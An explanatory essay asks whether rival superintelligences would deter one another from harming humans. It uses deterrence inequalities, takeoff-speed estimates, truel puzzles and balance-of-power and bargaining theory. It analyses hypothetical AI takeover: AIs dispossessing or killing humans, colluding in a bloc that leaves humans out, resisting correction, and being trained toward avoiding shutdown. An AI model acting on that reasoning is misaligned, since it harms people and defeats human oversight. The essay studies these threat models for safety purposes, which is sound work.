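# Would rival superintelligences restrain one another from harming humans?

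## What does it mean to say that rival superintelligences would restrain one another?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines a superintelligence as an AI system that is "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". A chess program beats every human player, but only at chess, whereas a superintelligence would have that kind of lead in science, business, strategy, negotiation and war.

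Many accounts of the danger feature a single superintelligence whose goals leave no room for people and that nobody is strong enough to stop. If there are several, they may be rivals, meaning AI systems with different goals and comparable power, each able to hurt the others. Some people think humans would be safer among rivals, because if an AI harmed humans, the other AIs might punish it, stop trusting it, or one day treat it as it treated the weak. Others reply that the AIs would make agreements with one another that left humans out, or that their competition would destroy what humans need.

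### The vocabulary

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *singleton* for a world with one power at the top. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes this power as a single decision-making agency that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. The term also refers to the agency itself, which may be one machine or a bloc. In a multipolar world, several agents hold comparable power and none can dominate the rest alone.

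Deterrence means preventing an act by making the expected punishment larger than the expected gain. Suppose a train ticket costs 2 pounds and the fine for travelling without one is 100 pounds. A passenger who cares only about money will buy the ticket once the chance of meeting an inspector passes 2%, so the railway does not need an inspector on every train.

Reputation is what others infer about an agent's future conduct from its past conduct. If a builder walks off a job half-finished, the neighbours hire someone else. Reputation matters most in a repeated game, where the same players meet again and can reward or punish earlier behaviour. A café that depends on regular customers has much more reason to serve decent coffee than a kiosk beside a monument, whose customers will never return.

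A commitment problem arises when parties cannot bind their future selves to an agreement that would benefit both now. In a place without courts, for example, a lender and a borrower would both gain if the borrower invested the money and repaid it with interest. But once he has the money, he does better by keeping it. The lender can foresee this, so she never lends. Similarly, a weak party has little reason to rely on a strong party's promise if the strong party will be even stronger next year.

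### When an attack pays

The basic condition fits on one line. Let g stand for what an AI would gain by attacking humans (their land and energy, say, or freedom from their interference), c for the direct cost of the attack, p for the probability that someone punishes it, and L for the loss it suffers in that case. The AI attacks if

g − c > p × L

and holds back if the right-hand side is larger. Equivalently, deterrence works when p is greater than (g − c) / L.

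With hypothetical values of 1 for the gain, 0.2 for the cost and 100 for the possible loss, the attack nets 0.8, so any chance of punishment above 0.8% (0.8 divided by 100) deters it. The threshold is that low because the AI would be risking everything it has for a small gain. If the loss is 10, the threshold rises to 8%. If the loss is only 0.5, no chance of punishment is high enough, because even a certain loss would be smaller than the net gain. A larger gain also raises the threshold. With a gain of 50 and the original loss of 100, the chance of punishment has to exceed 49.8%.

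The probability p is the AI's own estimate, which may differ from the true chance, and it covers only punishment that the attack itself causes. Suppose the AI faces a 5% risk of destruction by its rivals even if it leaves humans alone, and attacking humans would raise this to 5.5%. Then p is half a percentage point, and in the worked example the AI attacks. The condition also assumes that the AI weighs outcomes by their probability and cares about what it stands to lose.

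Human societies rely on this kind of calculation. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that even particularly evil people mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable, because it isn't in their interests. She argues from this that an AI might behave acceptably without sharing human values exactly. She also expects incentives to restrain fewer kinds of minds as those minds become more capable. One reason, suggested by the inequality, is that a more capable AI needs fewer resources to attack and is more likely to get away with it.

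### Four ways to fill in the punishment

People who expect restraint do not all have the same p and L in mind.

The simplest version is punishment by rivals at least as strong as the attacker. They notice the attack on humans and strike back, and L is whatever they can destroy or seize, which could be enormous. But p may be low, because striking back at a superintelligence would take a lot of resources, and the rivals would have to value humans enough to use them.

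According to the precedent argument, AIs would avoid dispossessing humans because doing so would make weaker AIs expect the same treatment. Similarly, partners in a firm may prefer not to start pushing out the oldest partner without paying for his share, since each of them will eventually be the oldest. An AI that attacked humans would suffer the loss later, perhaps from an AI that does not exist yet, so the argument requires the attacker to believe that it could one day be the weaker party.

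Loss of trust requires no violence, because other AIs can stop trading with the offender or leave it out of their alliances. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter on how artificial minds might join human civilisation, gives the human example of refusing to hire someone who has broken a contract. The refuser gives up little, so p could be much higher than for a war, though L is smaller. This kind of restraint depends on whether the other AIs see bad faith towards humans as a sign of bad faith towards themselves.

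An AI might also be restrained by an unseen observer, a possible stronger being whose existence it can only infer, such as a simulator, an alien civilisation or another superintelligence. The AI would be like a shopper who sees a dark glass dome in the ceiling and doesn't know whether it holds a camera. In this case, p becomes the chance that the observer exists, is watching, and would punish this particular act. Unlike the other routes, this one could in principle restrain a singleton, because it needs no visible rival.

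### Competition for resources

Rivalry changes several terms of the inequality, in opposite directions. An AI that uses its forces against humans has fewer left to guard against the other AIs, so c goes up. Rivals that don't want it to grow by taking human land and power stations have a reason to stop it even if they don't care about humans, which raises p. The Foresight Institute also describes an interest in general order, since a small player among many gains from upholding the framework that lets it draw on everyone else's work.

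But rivalry also raises g, the gain from attacking, because an AI that leaves humans' resources alone may fall behind one that takes them. If the AI in the worked example would lose 3 by falling behind, its gain from attacking rises from 1 to 4, and the chance of punishment needed to deter it rises from 0.8% to 3.8%. This can happen even when the AIs' goals don't look opposed. Grace imagines one agent that wants everything to be red and another that wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the agents are probably still in conflict if either project might fail for lack of energy.

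Bostrom writes that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve some problems, including arms races and a race into space that burns up the resources there. An arms race can also end in a first strike. The Foresight Institute warns that an actor that expects a rival to become able to take over the world has a reason to destroy that rival first, even if such a takeover is impossible. Humans could die in such a war without being anyone's target.

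### Peace among AIs, and peace with humans

The dispute depends on the difference between peace among AIs and peace between AIs and humans. Rival AIs may well have strong reasons not to attack one another, but it does not follow that they have reasons to defend humans, or even to refrain from attacking them.

Suppose, in the worked example, that an AI attacking a rival would directly lose 5 instead of 0.2, because the rival fights back. The attack would leave it 4 worse off even if no other AI responded, so the two would keep the peace without a third party. An AI attacking humans would still directly lose only 0.2, so restraint would depend entirely on p, the chance that other AIs notice the attack and punish it. If they were certain to notice but had only one chance in 500 of punishing it, p would be 0.2%. That is below the 0.8% needed, so the same AIs would be deterred from attacking one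 another but not from attacking humans.

Better cooperation between the AIs might even widen the gap. Bostrom observes that a singleton could grow out of a shared code of conduct, without conquest. If agents favor others that follow the code, and can monitor compliance well enough, then joining is in each agent's interest and the code may spread to everyone. This process doesn't determine who counts as a member. A code that covered humans would protect them well, but one that covered only AIs would unite the former rivals into a single bloc, which is what a multipolar world was supposed to spare humans from facing.

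In AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, an American and a Chinese superintelligence solve their commitment problem by jointly designing a third AI whose overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty between them. The essay *gradual paths to collective flourishing* cites this as a reason to think coordination is fairly easy, assuming people have already learned to make superintelligences share their goals. Without that assumption, the treaty could divide the world between the two AIs, and the enforcer would uphold those terms because it upholds whatever its makers wrote.

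### Where the idea came from

The idea that AI systems could restrain one another predates any system that could test it. In a 1988 remark quoted by the Foresight Institute, Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, suggested that "AI systems can control AI systems", by analogy with institutions that control other institutions. The remark leaves open on whose behalf they would do so.

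In 2005 Bostrom described what can happen when one of several states turns bad. Other states may outcompete it or intervene by force, some of its people can leave, and better-run neighbours may inspire reform or revolution. None of this would work against a bad "singleton", his term for a world's only power. He still thought it more likely than not that Earth would end up with one. His examples also come from a world of human states, where the neighbours who intervene or take in emigrants are people too.

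In *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), the economist Robin Hanson argued that humans could live with minds very different from their own. He was answering the philosopher David Chalmers, who had written that a powerful AI with the wrong values would mean disaster by human standards. Hanson objected that people already live in peace with foreigners whose values they do not share. They do so through trade, contracts, law and treaties, which he said depend far less on empathy than on "our ways to make commitments and to monitor key acts". He concluded that the problem to work on is commitment, and that differences in values matter much less.

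Hanson did not claim that peace among AIs would automatically extend to humans. In a note added later, he recommended that humans and AIs live intermingled, so that natural alliances would include both, and that the same institutions keep peace among AIs and between AIs and humans. The second recommendation is meant to extend the peace to humans, and it suggests a legal version of the precedent argument. Hanson also saw that peace might not be enough, noting that when cars replaced horses, most horses could not earn enough to live on. His remedy for people was modest savings and secure property rights, but this leaves open why far stronger AIs would go on respecting human property. Unlike the foreigners in his comparison, who could usually offer something worth trading for, the horses soon had nothing to offer.

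Bostrom returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 17* (2015), a set of reading-group notes on the first part of the book's eleventh chapter, records that a multipolar outcome might arise naturally or that people might arrange one for safety. Much of the discussion concerns what would happen to humans if nobody attacked anyone. If machines that replace workers were cheap, regulation light and property rights strong, wages would fall to roughly the price of the machines, perhaps below what a person needs to live. Owners of capital would become very rich, and everyone else would depend on charity or redistribution. So even if restraint prevented all violence and theft, many people's survival would remain uncertain.

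The idea reached a wide public in December 2015, when Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI. Part of their motive was rivalry with Google. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* include a message of 25 May 2015 in which Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. By December, Altman was also arguing that having many AIs would help with safety. He told the journalist Steven Levy that most humans are good and together they contain the bad ones, and that in the same way "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors".

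Altman's version assumes that most of the AIs are on the humans' side, so it describes allies policing the other AIs. The claim that self-interested rivals would deter one another doesn't require any AI to be good, which makes it more ambitious and, if true, more useful.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to the interview within days in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He granted that if AI improved slowly, people would probably have many roughly equal systems and time to adjust them until they cooperated. But he doubted that progress would be slow. An AI might be about as clever as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and started building a ring around the sun. There would then be no time for many roughly equal systems to emerge. He also objected that Musk and Altman discussed who would use AI but assumed that people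 could control it. An AI more powerful than its makers might refuse their corrections.

The objection about speed fails if several systems stay comparable for long enough, but the objection about control does not depend on speed. If progress is slow and control still fails, we would have several strong AIs with their own goals and no loyalty to humans, and only self-interest could restrain them.

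Both halves of the argument have continued since. Alexander returned to the subject in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which discusses AI models that anyone can download and run. Defenders of these models still maintain that good people can use them to protect themselves against bad people. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a deterrence regime between nations, in which a state that seeks AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. How superintelligences would behave towards one another has been studied less. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, Beren Millidge (2026) says that with a singleton the task is at least clear, because we need to give it the right goals. In a world of perhaps trillions of competing AIs, he says, "we kind of have no real clue what's going on".

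## Would there be several comparably powerful systems, and for how long?

Punishment by rivals, the precedent argument and loss of trust all depend on other AIs being strong enough to matter. If one AI could disable all the others, p, the chance of punishment, would fall to zero. Assadi (2026) defends the precedent argument in *The case for AI property rights* but accepts this exception. He writes that if only one agent matters, "there are no coordination problems", and that agent has no practical reason not to take everything.

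Bostrom calls a lead of this size a decisive strategic advantage. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, describes Bostrom's account of how one project might gain it through a fast takeoff, in which AI goes quickly from human level to superintelligence. The first project to reach superintelligence does so while the others are still near human level, and then disables them. In a slow takeoff, the others have time to catch up. Bostrom also thought an AI would be more likely than a human organisation to use such an advantage, partly because an organisation's members have doubts, pursue their own interests and leak secrets.

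### How AI could speed up its own development

A fast takeoff could come from a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen once AI systems can do all AI research. The hardware needed to train a leading model can probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards, and they expect this number to rise to many millions within a few years. These copies would look for better AI software, which would make them more productive researchers, and so on. If progress kept accelerating in this way without new chips, they would call it a software intelligence explosion.

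But discoveries get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones. Eth and Davidson use a toy model to compare the two effects. One AI writes one research paper a month, and after two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two AIs need three months to write the next 6 papers, then four AIs need 4.5 months to write 18, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the two AIs finish the next 3 papers in a month and a half, and four AIs finish the following 4.5 in a little over a month. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before, so in theory infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

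The parameter r expresses this as a single number. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. To double efficiency once, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling also takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Meanwhile the AI workforce has doubled. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2

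which is exactly 1 when r is 1. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and if r is 3 it takes only 63% as long. This is why r above 1 gives an explosion, at least until the software approaches physical limits.

Progress can still be fast for a while if r is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings give about a 30-fold improvement in a bit under a year, starting from systems that can already replace human AI researchers.

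### How likely is an explosion?

Nobody can measure r for fully automated research yet, so Eth and Davidson use estimates from human research, most of them by the research group Epoch AI. The central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 1.6 for the amount of data that AIs need to learn by trial and error. Eth and Davidson conclude that r is probably above 1.

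Assadi puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at only 5 to 10%. The lowest estimate of r comes from chess, and he considers it the most reliable because the researchers had a continuous record of changes to Stockfish, a leading chess program. Other estimates rely on rough stand-ins for research effort, such as the number of computer science degrees awarded in Britain. Where good measurements exist outside AI, as for soybean yields, r is typically below 1, although semiconductors are an exception. Based on these data, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that r has recently been above 1 in AI.

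He then lowers the figure because the past estimates come from a period when computing power and data were growing too. In a software intelligence explosion, progress would be too fast for anyone to build many new chips, and the AIs would have to generate all their own data. An AI could do this for subjects like chess, but not for subjects like geography, where discovering new facts requires observing the world.

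Eth and Davidson agree that fixed hardware would limit the number of experiments, and that training each new generation could take months. But they point out that better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need, and they expect this to continue. The main question is how far better software can make up for the lack of additional chips, and the historical data can't settle it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes the evidence for r above 1 as suggestive but highly uncertain, and recommends targeted experiments. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson has since estimated about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

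Assadi last edited his essay in January 2026, and most of the news since then has supported expectations of fast progress. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that in August AI systems did 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, describes a study of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

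*Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. The post itself is more cautious, putting the chance that a superintelligence able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 at a little under 50%.

Assadi's 5 to 10% is for an explosion on fixed hardware, and Anthropic's hardware is growing, so none of this directly refutes him. Sceptics quoted in *Iron Makes Iron* object that the company's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' capabilities, and that Anthropic removed a lot of data from METR's public report. If the chips explain the acceleration, it is only weak evidence about r. A leader can still pull away by buying chips, but competitors can see a data centre and build their own, whereas an improvement in software might stay secret.

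Assadi also expects a slow takeoff because AIs' skills are so uneven. The models he describes could solve olympiad problems in mathematics but struggled to book a flight. He infers that AIs will work alongside humans for a long time, with no single moment at which they overtake us. This seems right for the economy as a whole. The argument is weaker for the feedback loop, because an AI that can't book a flight may still be very good at AI research.

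### How close are the leading developers?

No developer is currently far ahead of all the others. Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 more models took the lead, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks and always for less than 100 days. In June 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 161.3 and Anthropic's 161.0, a difference well within the margin of error. Google's and Meta's best models each scored about 155, and the best Chinese model scored 153.

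Some of the 17 leading models came from the same developer. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 led one after the other, keeping the company in the lead for 194 consecutive days. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 times since March 2023 that the record passed from one developer to another. Some of the changes of leader also rest on differences too small to distinguish from noise.

Other developers are further behind. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. A group without its own leading laboratory would be about as far behind as open models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by four months on average, or six on a stricter test. These estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four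 to six months on public tests but eight to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't prepare for.

All these figures can also miss the most capable models because, as Epoch points out, leading laboratories do not always release them. In a feedback loop, the unreleased models would matter most, because they would be doing the research.

### What a four-month lag is worth

Suppose two developers have the same hardware and make the same discoveries, but the second makes each one four months later. If software efficiency doubles every year, the leader is 26% ahead. If it doubles every six months, which is Eth and Davidson's estimate of the recent pace, the leader is 59% ahead. With either lead, the second developer's AIs could still seriously harm the leader's. But if efficiency doubles every month, four months amount to four doublings, or a factor of 16, so the leader could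 run 16 million AI researchers while the other ran 1 million.

The effect is even stronger when progress accelerates. Suppose both developers follow the toy model, but the second starts four months after the first. After seven months, the leader has 4 AIs in the version that fizzles and 128 in the version that explodes. The second developer has 2 in both versions.

In both versions, the second developer is never more than four months behind. Suppose physical limits stop the explosion after ten doublings. The leader reaches that point in about seven and a half months, when it has 1,024 AIs and the second developer has 4. Four months later the second developer also has 1,024, unless the leader has stopped it by then. So even an extreme explosion doesn't guarantee a singleton, because the leader must also be able to disable everyone else before they catch up.

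Wu doubts a leader could reliably disable its rivals. Scientists in Germany discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945, and even then the United States did not gain control of the world. Turning a breakthrough into power takes time, during which rivals can work from the same scientific knowledge. Their task is also easier, because they only need enough strength to resist. Some may work in secret, so the leader doesn't know whom to disable.

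The point about resistance is the strongest, because even a much weaker AI might be able to do enough harm to deter an attack. The nuclear example is weaker, because people built the bomb at human speed and those who decided how to use it had many reasons for restraint. An AI with 256 times as many researchers as its nearest competitor might go from breakthrough to power much faster, and the competitor would have fewer researchers to find a defence.

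### Copies and rivals

The world could contain a vast number of AIs but very few rivals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the number of AIs the world can run at a given level of ability could grow about 25-fold a year, as running a model becomes about 10 times cheaper and available computing power grows about 2.5 times each year. Most of these AIs would be copies of a few models. Wu expects that the parts of a single AI system would never betray the whole, because they share the same goal.

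Copies of the same system could still come into conflict, depending on what their goal refers to. Two copies that both want the world to contain as many paperclips as possible have no reason to fight, since either is happy for the other to make them. If each copy wants to own the paperclips itself, they conflict even though they are identical. Copies could also come to want different things if they have different memories or work for different employers. But copies that do share a goal would have no reason to punish one another for attacking humans to achieve it. A thousand of them would make the attack stronger without increasing p.

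The same problem might arise between models from different companies. Developers use similar methods and much of the same text, so their AIs may resemble one another without being copies. Wu suggests that training could repeatedly reinforce the goal of not being switched off, so that separately built systems behave similarly. He takes this as a reason to expect evenly matched competitors. He may be right about the goal of survival, since each AI would want its own survival and not the others'. But similar goals for the world as a whole would give them reason to cooperate. Assadi remarks that most leading models seem to have values much closer to his own than the average person's. This is only his impression of what the models say, but if he is right, the models' values must also be fairly close to one another.

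We can't count rivals by counting machines or companies. If three developers each run a million copies of their model, there are three million AIs but at most three rivals, provided that the copies keep their model's goals. If two of the models aim for the same kind of world, there are only two rivals. The number could fall further if AIs with different goals merged or built a joint successor.

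## When would fear of stronger rivals deter an attack on humans?

If several comparably powerful AIs exist, one that is thinking of attacking humans has to consider whether any of the others would respond. Humans may be too weak to make a serious threat of their own, so another AI would have to make one on their behalf. Strategists call this extended deterrence, and it is harder to make believable than a threat to defend oneself. During the Cold War, many West Europeans wondered whether an American president would risk a Soviet attack on New York to defend Paris.

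A rival can punish an attack on humans only if it notices the attack and works out who was responsible. It must also be able to hurt the attacker, and it must do better by punishing than by staying out. The chance of punishment, p, is therefore a product:

p = chance of detection × chance that a rival is able to punish × chance that it is willing

Each chance assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose the chances are 90%, 80% and 1%. Then p is 0.72%, just under the 0.8% above which the AI in the worked example would be deterred. Perfect detection would raise p only to 0.8%, where the AI has no reason to prefer either course. If detection stayed at 90% but the chance of willingness rose from 1% to 2%, p would be 1.44% and the AI would hold back.

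Rival superintelligences would presumably notice if everyone died, but they might not know whom to blame. An engineered disease can look like a natural one. If an AI slowly bought up land and electricity until people could no longer afford food, the others might not even see this as an attack.

A rival's willingness to retaliate is harder to secure, partly because punishing an AI for killing humans would not bring them back. A rival may therefore have good reason to threaten punishment but no reason to follow through once the humans are dead. It could try to bind itself in advance, for instance by building a weapon that fires automatically and letting the other AIs inspect it, but it would do this only if it already wanted humans to survive. Deterrence should work better against a slow or partial attack than against a sudden and complete one, because a threat to defend survivors is easier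 to believe than a threat to retaliate after everyone is dead.

### When rivals would gain from defending humans

In the worked example, an AI loses 5 by fighting a rival, so it will punish another AI's attack on humans only if it gains more than 5 from doing so.

The clearest case is an AI that works for humans. If it has really taken on the interests of its principals (the people it acts for), their deaths would be a disaster for it, and a loss of 5 to prevent them would be small by comparison. Altman's version of the argument relies on AIs like this. One loyal AI might be enough to deter the rest if it has comparable power. But its loyalty may be narrow. An AI that serves the citizens of one country, or the shareholders of one company, has no obvious reason to go to war for everyone else.

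An AI might also protect humans because they are its customers. If it expects to earn 0.5 a year for 20 years by selling things to people, their survival is worth 10 to it. If people become so poor that it earns only 0.1 a year, their survival is worth 2, and it will not spend 5 to save them. People would then be in the same position as Hanson's horses. Humans might last longer as allies than as customers. While people still run the power stations and chip factories, an AI that lets a rival kill them may lose its own supplies.

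An AI might care about humans a little, which could lead it to shelter some people or pass on a warning. But an AI that would give up 2 units of resources to keep humans alive will not fight a war for them that requires 5. Four such AIs would together be willing to give up 8, which is more than the war requires. Each would still prefer that the others contribute, so they need some way to divide the contributions.

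Even an AI that is completely indifferent to humans has a reason to intervene if the attack would make the attacker dangerously strong. This is the most promising case for people who want to rely on self-interest. But the rivals' reason to intervene grows along with the attacker's reason to attack. No rival will use resources worth 5 to keep the attacker from gaining resources worth 1. Rivals may well fight to keep it from gaining 50, but an attacker that could gain that much is much harder to deter. Rivals could also preserve the balance of power without saving the humans, by demanding a share of what the attacker takes or seizing some of it themselves.

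In the remaining case, no superintelligence works for humans, and humans have nothing to sell and too few resources to affect the balance of power. A rival that doesn't care about them gains nothing by punishing their killer, and might even welcome the attack if it feared that humans would build new competitors. The only restraint left is the attacker's uncertainty about its rivals' motives. This could still matter, because in the worked example the attacker needs to be more than 99.2% sure that nobody will punish it. However, a superintelligence that has studied its rivals for long enough might be that sure.

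### The three-way duel

Humans might survive because the AIs are too busy with one another to attack them. The mathematics of a three-person duel, sometimes called a truel, partly supports this hope.

In the puzzle *Triple Duel* (Lee, 1999), Smith always hits his target, Brown hits 80% of the time and Jones 50%. They draw lots for the order, then take turns firing single shots until only one is alive. Each may aim wherever he likes, and Jones may fire into the air.

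Smith and Brown should aim at each other, since each is the other's most dangerous opponent. Jones should miss on purpose until one of them is dead. If he killed Smith, Brown would have the next shot at him, and if he killed Brown, Smith would kill him for certain. By waiting, Jones gets the first shot at whoever is left.

Half the time, Smith fires before Brown and kills him. Jones then has one shot at Smith and survives with probability 1/2. The other half of the time, Brown fires first. He kills Smith with probability 4/5, after which Jones and Brown exchange shots with Jones starting, and Jones wins with probability 0.5 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 5/9. If Brown misses, Smith kills him and Jones again has a probability of 1/2. Overall, Jones survives with probability

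1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × (4/5 × 5/9 + 1/5 × 1/2) = 47/90

or about 52%. The worst shot has the best chance of survival. But the same calculation gives a very different answer if Jones hits only 1% of the time.

| Jones's hit rate | Smith survives | Brown survives | Jones survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30.0% | 17.8% | 52.2% |
| 1% | 59.4% | 39.5% | 1.1% |

In both versions, Smith and Brown ignore Jones while they are both alive, so he always makes it to the last two. The versions differ in his chances against whichever of them survives. His weakness protects him beyond that point only if he can still hurt the survivor. A rivalry between AIs might likewise protect humans while it lasted, but when it ended they would need a way to threaten the remaining AI.

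The advantage of being weak also depends on the rules. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral pick a shooter at random before every shot and don't let anyone fire into the air. If the players hit 100%, 80% and 50% of the time and always aim at their strongest opponent, they survive with probabilities of 29.0%, 34.8% and 36.2%, so the weakest still does best, but only slightly. His chance would fall to 21.7% if everyone picked targets at random. If everyone still aimed at the strongest opponent but he hit only 1% of the time, it would be about 1.1%, the same as in the puzzle. Amengual and Toral also consider a league in which players of every ability meet in all possible groups of three, and there the best shots win most often. The weakest player benefits only when the three abilities are fairly close.

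Another assumption in a truel is that each shooter wants to be the sole survivor. If the three only wanted to live, they could all fire into the air forever. Smith also gives up a chance to shoot Brown when he shoots at Jones, whereas a superintelligence might be able to attack humans and guard against its rivals at the same time.

### Players who never change the outcome

Humans might hope to be useful in a coalition even if they were weak on their own. A small party in a parliament can be very powerful when neither large party has a majority without it.

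Political scientists have worked out when fear of stronger rivals protects weak states. In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (1986), Niou and Ordeshook assume that leaders want more resources but care first about survival, and that they consider where an alliance or war will leave them before joining it. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose expand this theory in *The Balance of Power* (1989). A coalition wins if it holds more than half of all resources. A state is essential if it can turn at least one losing coalition into a winning one, and inessential otherwise.

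Suppose three AIs have strengths of 120, 100 and 79, and humans have a strength of 1. The total is 300, so a coalition needs more than 150 to win. Any two AIs have a majority, since even the two weakest have 179 between them, and no single AI can reach a majority by adding the humans' 1. Humans therefore never change the outcome. The weakest AI is essential, because either of the others wins with its help and loses alone.

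Suppose three AIs have strengths of 120, 100 and 79, and humans have a strength of 1. If the two stronger AIs destroyed the weakest and divided its resources equally, they would have 159.5 and 139.5. The strongest would then hold a majority on its own and could destroy its partner next. The AI with 100 can foresee this, so it has a selfish reason to refuse. But if the strongest AI destroyed the humans and took their resources, the strengths would be 121, 100 and 79, and any two AIs would still hold a majority. The other AIs would be no less safe, so they would not have this selfish reason to object.

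A weak player can sometimes be essential. If three AIs have strengths of 150, 100 and 49, and humans have a strength of 1, the strongest AI has exactly half of the total. It would win with the humans' help, and the other two AIs would need the humans just to hold it to a draw. But if the strengths shifted slightly, to 148, 101, 50 and 1, the humans would again make no difference. To rely on their value as allies, humans would have to keep the AIs almost perfectly balanced or keep a much larger share of the world's resources for themselves.

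Ordeshook and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of stability. In a system-stable world, no state risks losing its sovereignty. In a resource-stable world, wealth and power can shift only because some economies grow faster than others, and never by force. If the AIs treated any seizure as a threat and always formed a coalition to reverse it, even inessential humans would be safe. But in the example the seizure is worth only 1, and the AIs would probably use up more than that reversing it. To reverse it anyway, they would have to care about the rule against seizures itself, or about what breaking it would lead to.

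### Why rational rivals might still fight

A deterrent threat is a threat of war, and war destroys things that both sides want. The political scientist James Fearon based a theory of war on this point in 1995. There should be some peaceful deal that both sides prefer to fighting, so a theory of war has to explain why they sometimes fail to reach one. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's theory to a possible conflict between AIs and people.

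Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute resources worth 1 in total. War destroys a fraction d of them, and the winner takes the rest. If A would win with probability w, then A expects w(1 − d) from fighting and B expects (1 − w)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, which is less than 1, so some peaceful division always gives both sides more. If w is 50% and d is 20%, each side expects 0.4 from war, so both prefer any deal that gives each more than 0.4.

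Two AIs that disagree about an attack on humans should prefer a deal to a war. This makes peace between them more likely, but it is less helpful for deterring attacks on humans. An AI that values human lives can insist on their safety as part of the deal, but one that only objects to the attacker growing stronger can accept other compensation and let the attack proceed.

The theory also implies that a very weak party can demand little for itself. Suppose a superintelligence would have a 99.9% chance of winning a war against humans, and the war would destroy only 0.1% of the resources. Humans would expect to get about 0.1% of the resources by fighting, and the AI would expect 99.8%. Both would prefer a peaceful deal that gave humans between 0.1% and 0.2%. Goldstein applies the model only to AIs of roughly human-level power. He says models of strategic conflict don't help explain how people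 treat ant-hills they step on, because the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power widens.

Bargaining between comparable rivals can fail because each side has information the other lacks. Suppose A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, while B thinks it has a 60% chance. With d at 20%, A demands at least 0.56 and B at least 0.48. Their demands total 1.04, so no deal will satisfy both. Sharing information honestly might close the gap, but each side gains from appearing stronger than it is.

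Goldstein expects this problem to be severe between humans and AIs. Multiple-choice test scores are a poor guide to who would win a war, nobody has fought such a war before, and humans may refuse to believe that an AI could beat them. Rival AIs might judge one another better than humans can, but they could still make serious mistakes if they were changing quickly or keeping their best weapons secret.

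Bargaining can also fail because of a commitment problem, particularly when power is shifting. Suppose two AIs will divide resources worth 1 in each of ten years. The declining AI would win a war now with probability 50%, but from next year this falls to 10%. A war in any year settles the division for good and destroys 20% of the resources from then on. By fighting now, the declining AI can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4. If it waits, it can get at most 1 in the first year, even if the rising AI hands over everything. After that, the rising AI needs to offer it only 0.1 × 0.8 × 9 = 0.72 over the remaining nine years, so waiting is worth at most 1.72. The rising AI would promise more to avoid a war now, but the declining AI couldn't trust it to keep the promise. So the declining AI attacks, even though both sides know all the odds.

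Israel attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for a similar reason. Goldstein notes that rivals may still be able to bargain when power shifts gradually, and that sudden leaps are more dangerous. AIs could make such a leap if a software intelligence explosion turned a lag of a few months into an enormous gap. An AI that saw its rival about to pull far ahead might conclude that this was its last chance to fight, in which case fear of a stronger rival would cause a war instead of preventing one.

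Some deals between rival AIs would change the balance of power between them. In the Six Day War of 1967, both sides wanted the Golan Heights because the high ground gave its holder a military advantage, so any agreement about the territory would also have changed the odds in the next war. Chip factories and power stations might matter to AIs in the same way. If neither AI could let the other have them, leaving them under human control might be the only arrangement both could accept. Humans would then be safe as a buffer for as long as each AI could see that the other wasn't secretly taking over these sites.

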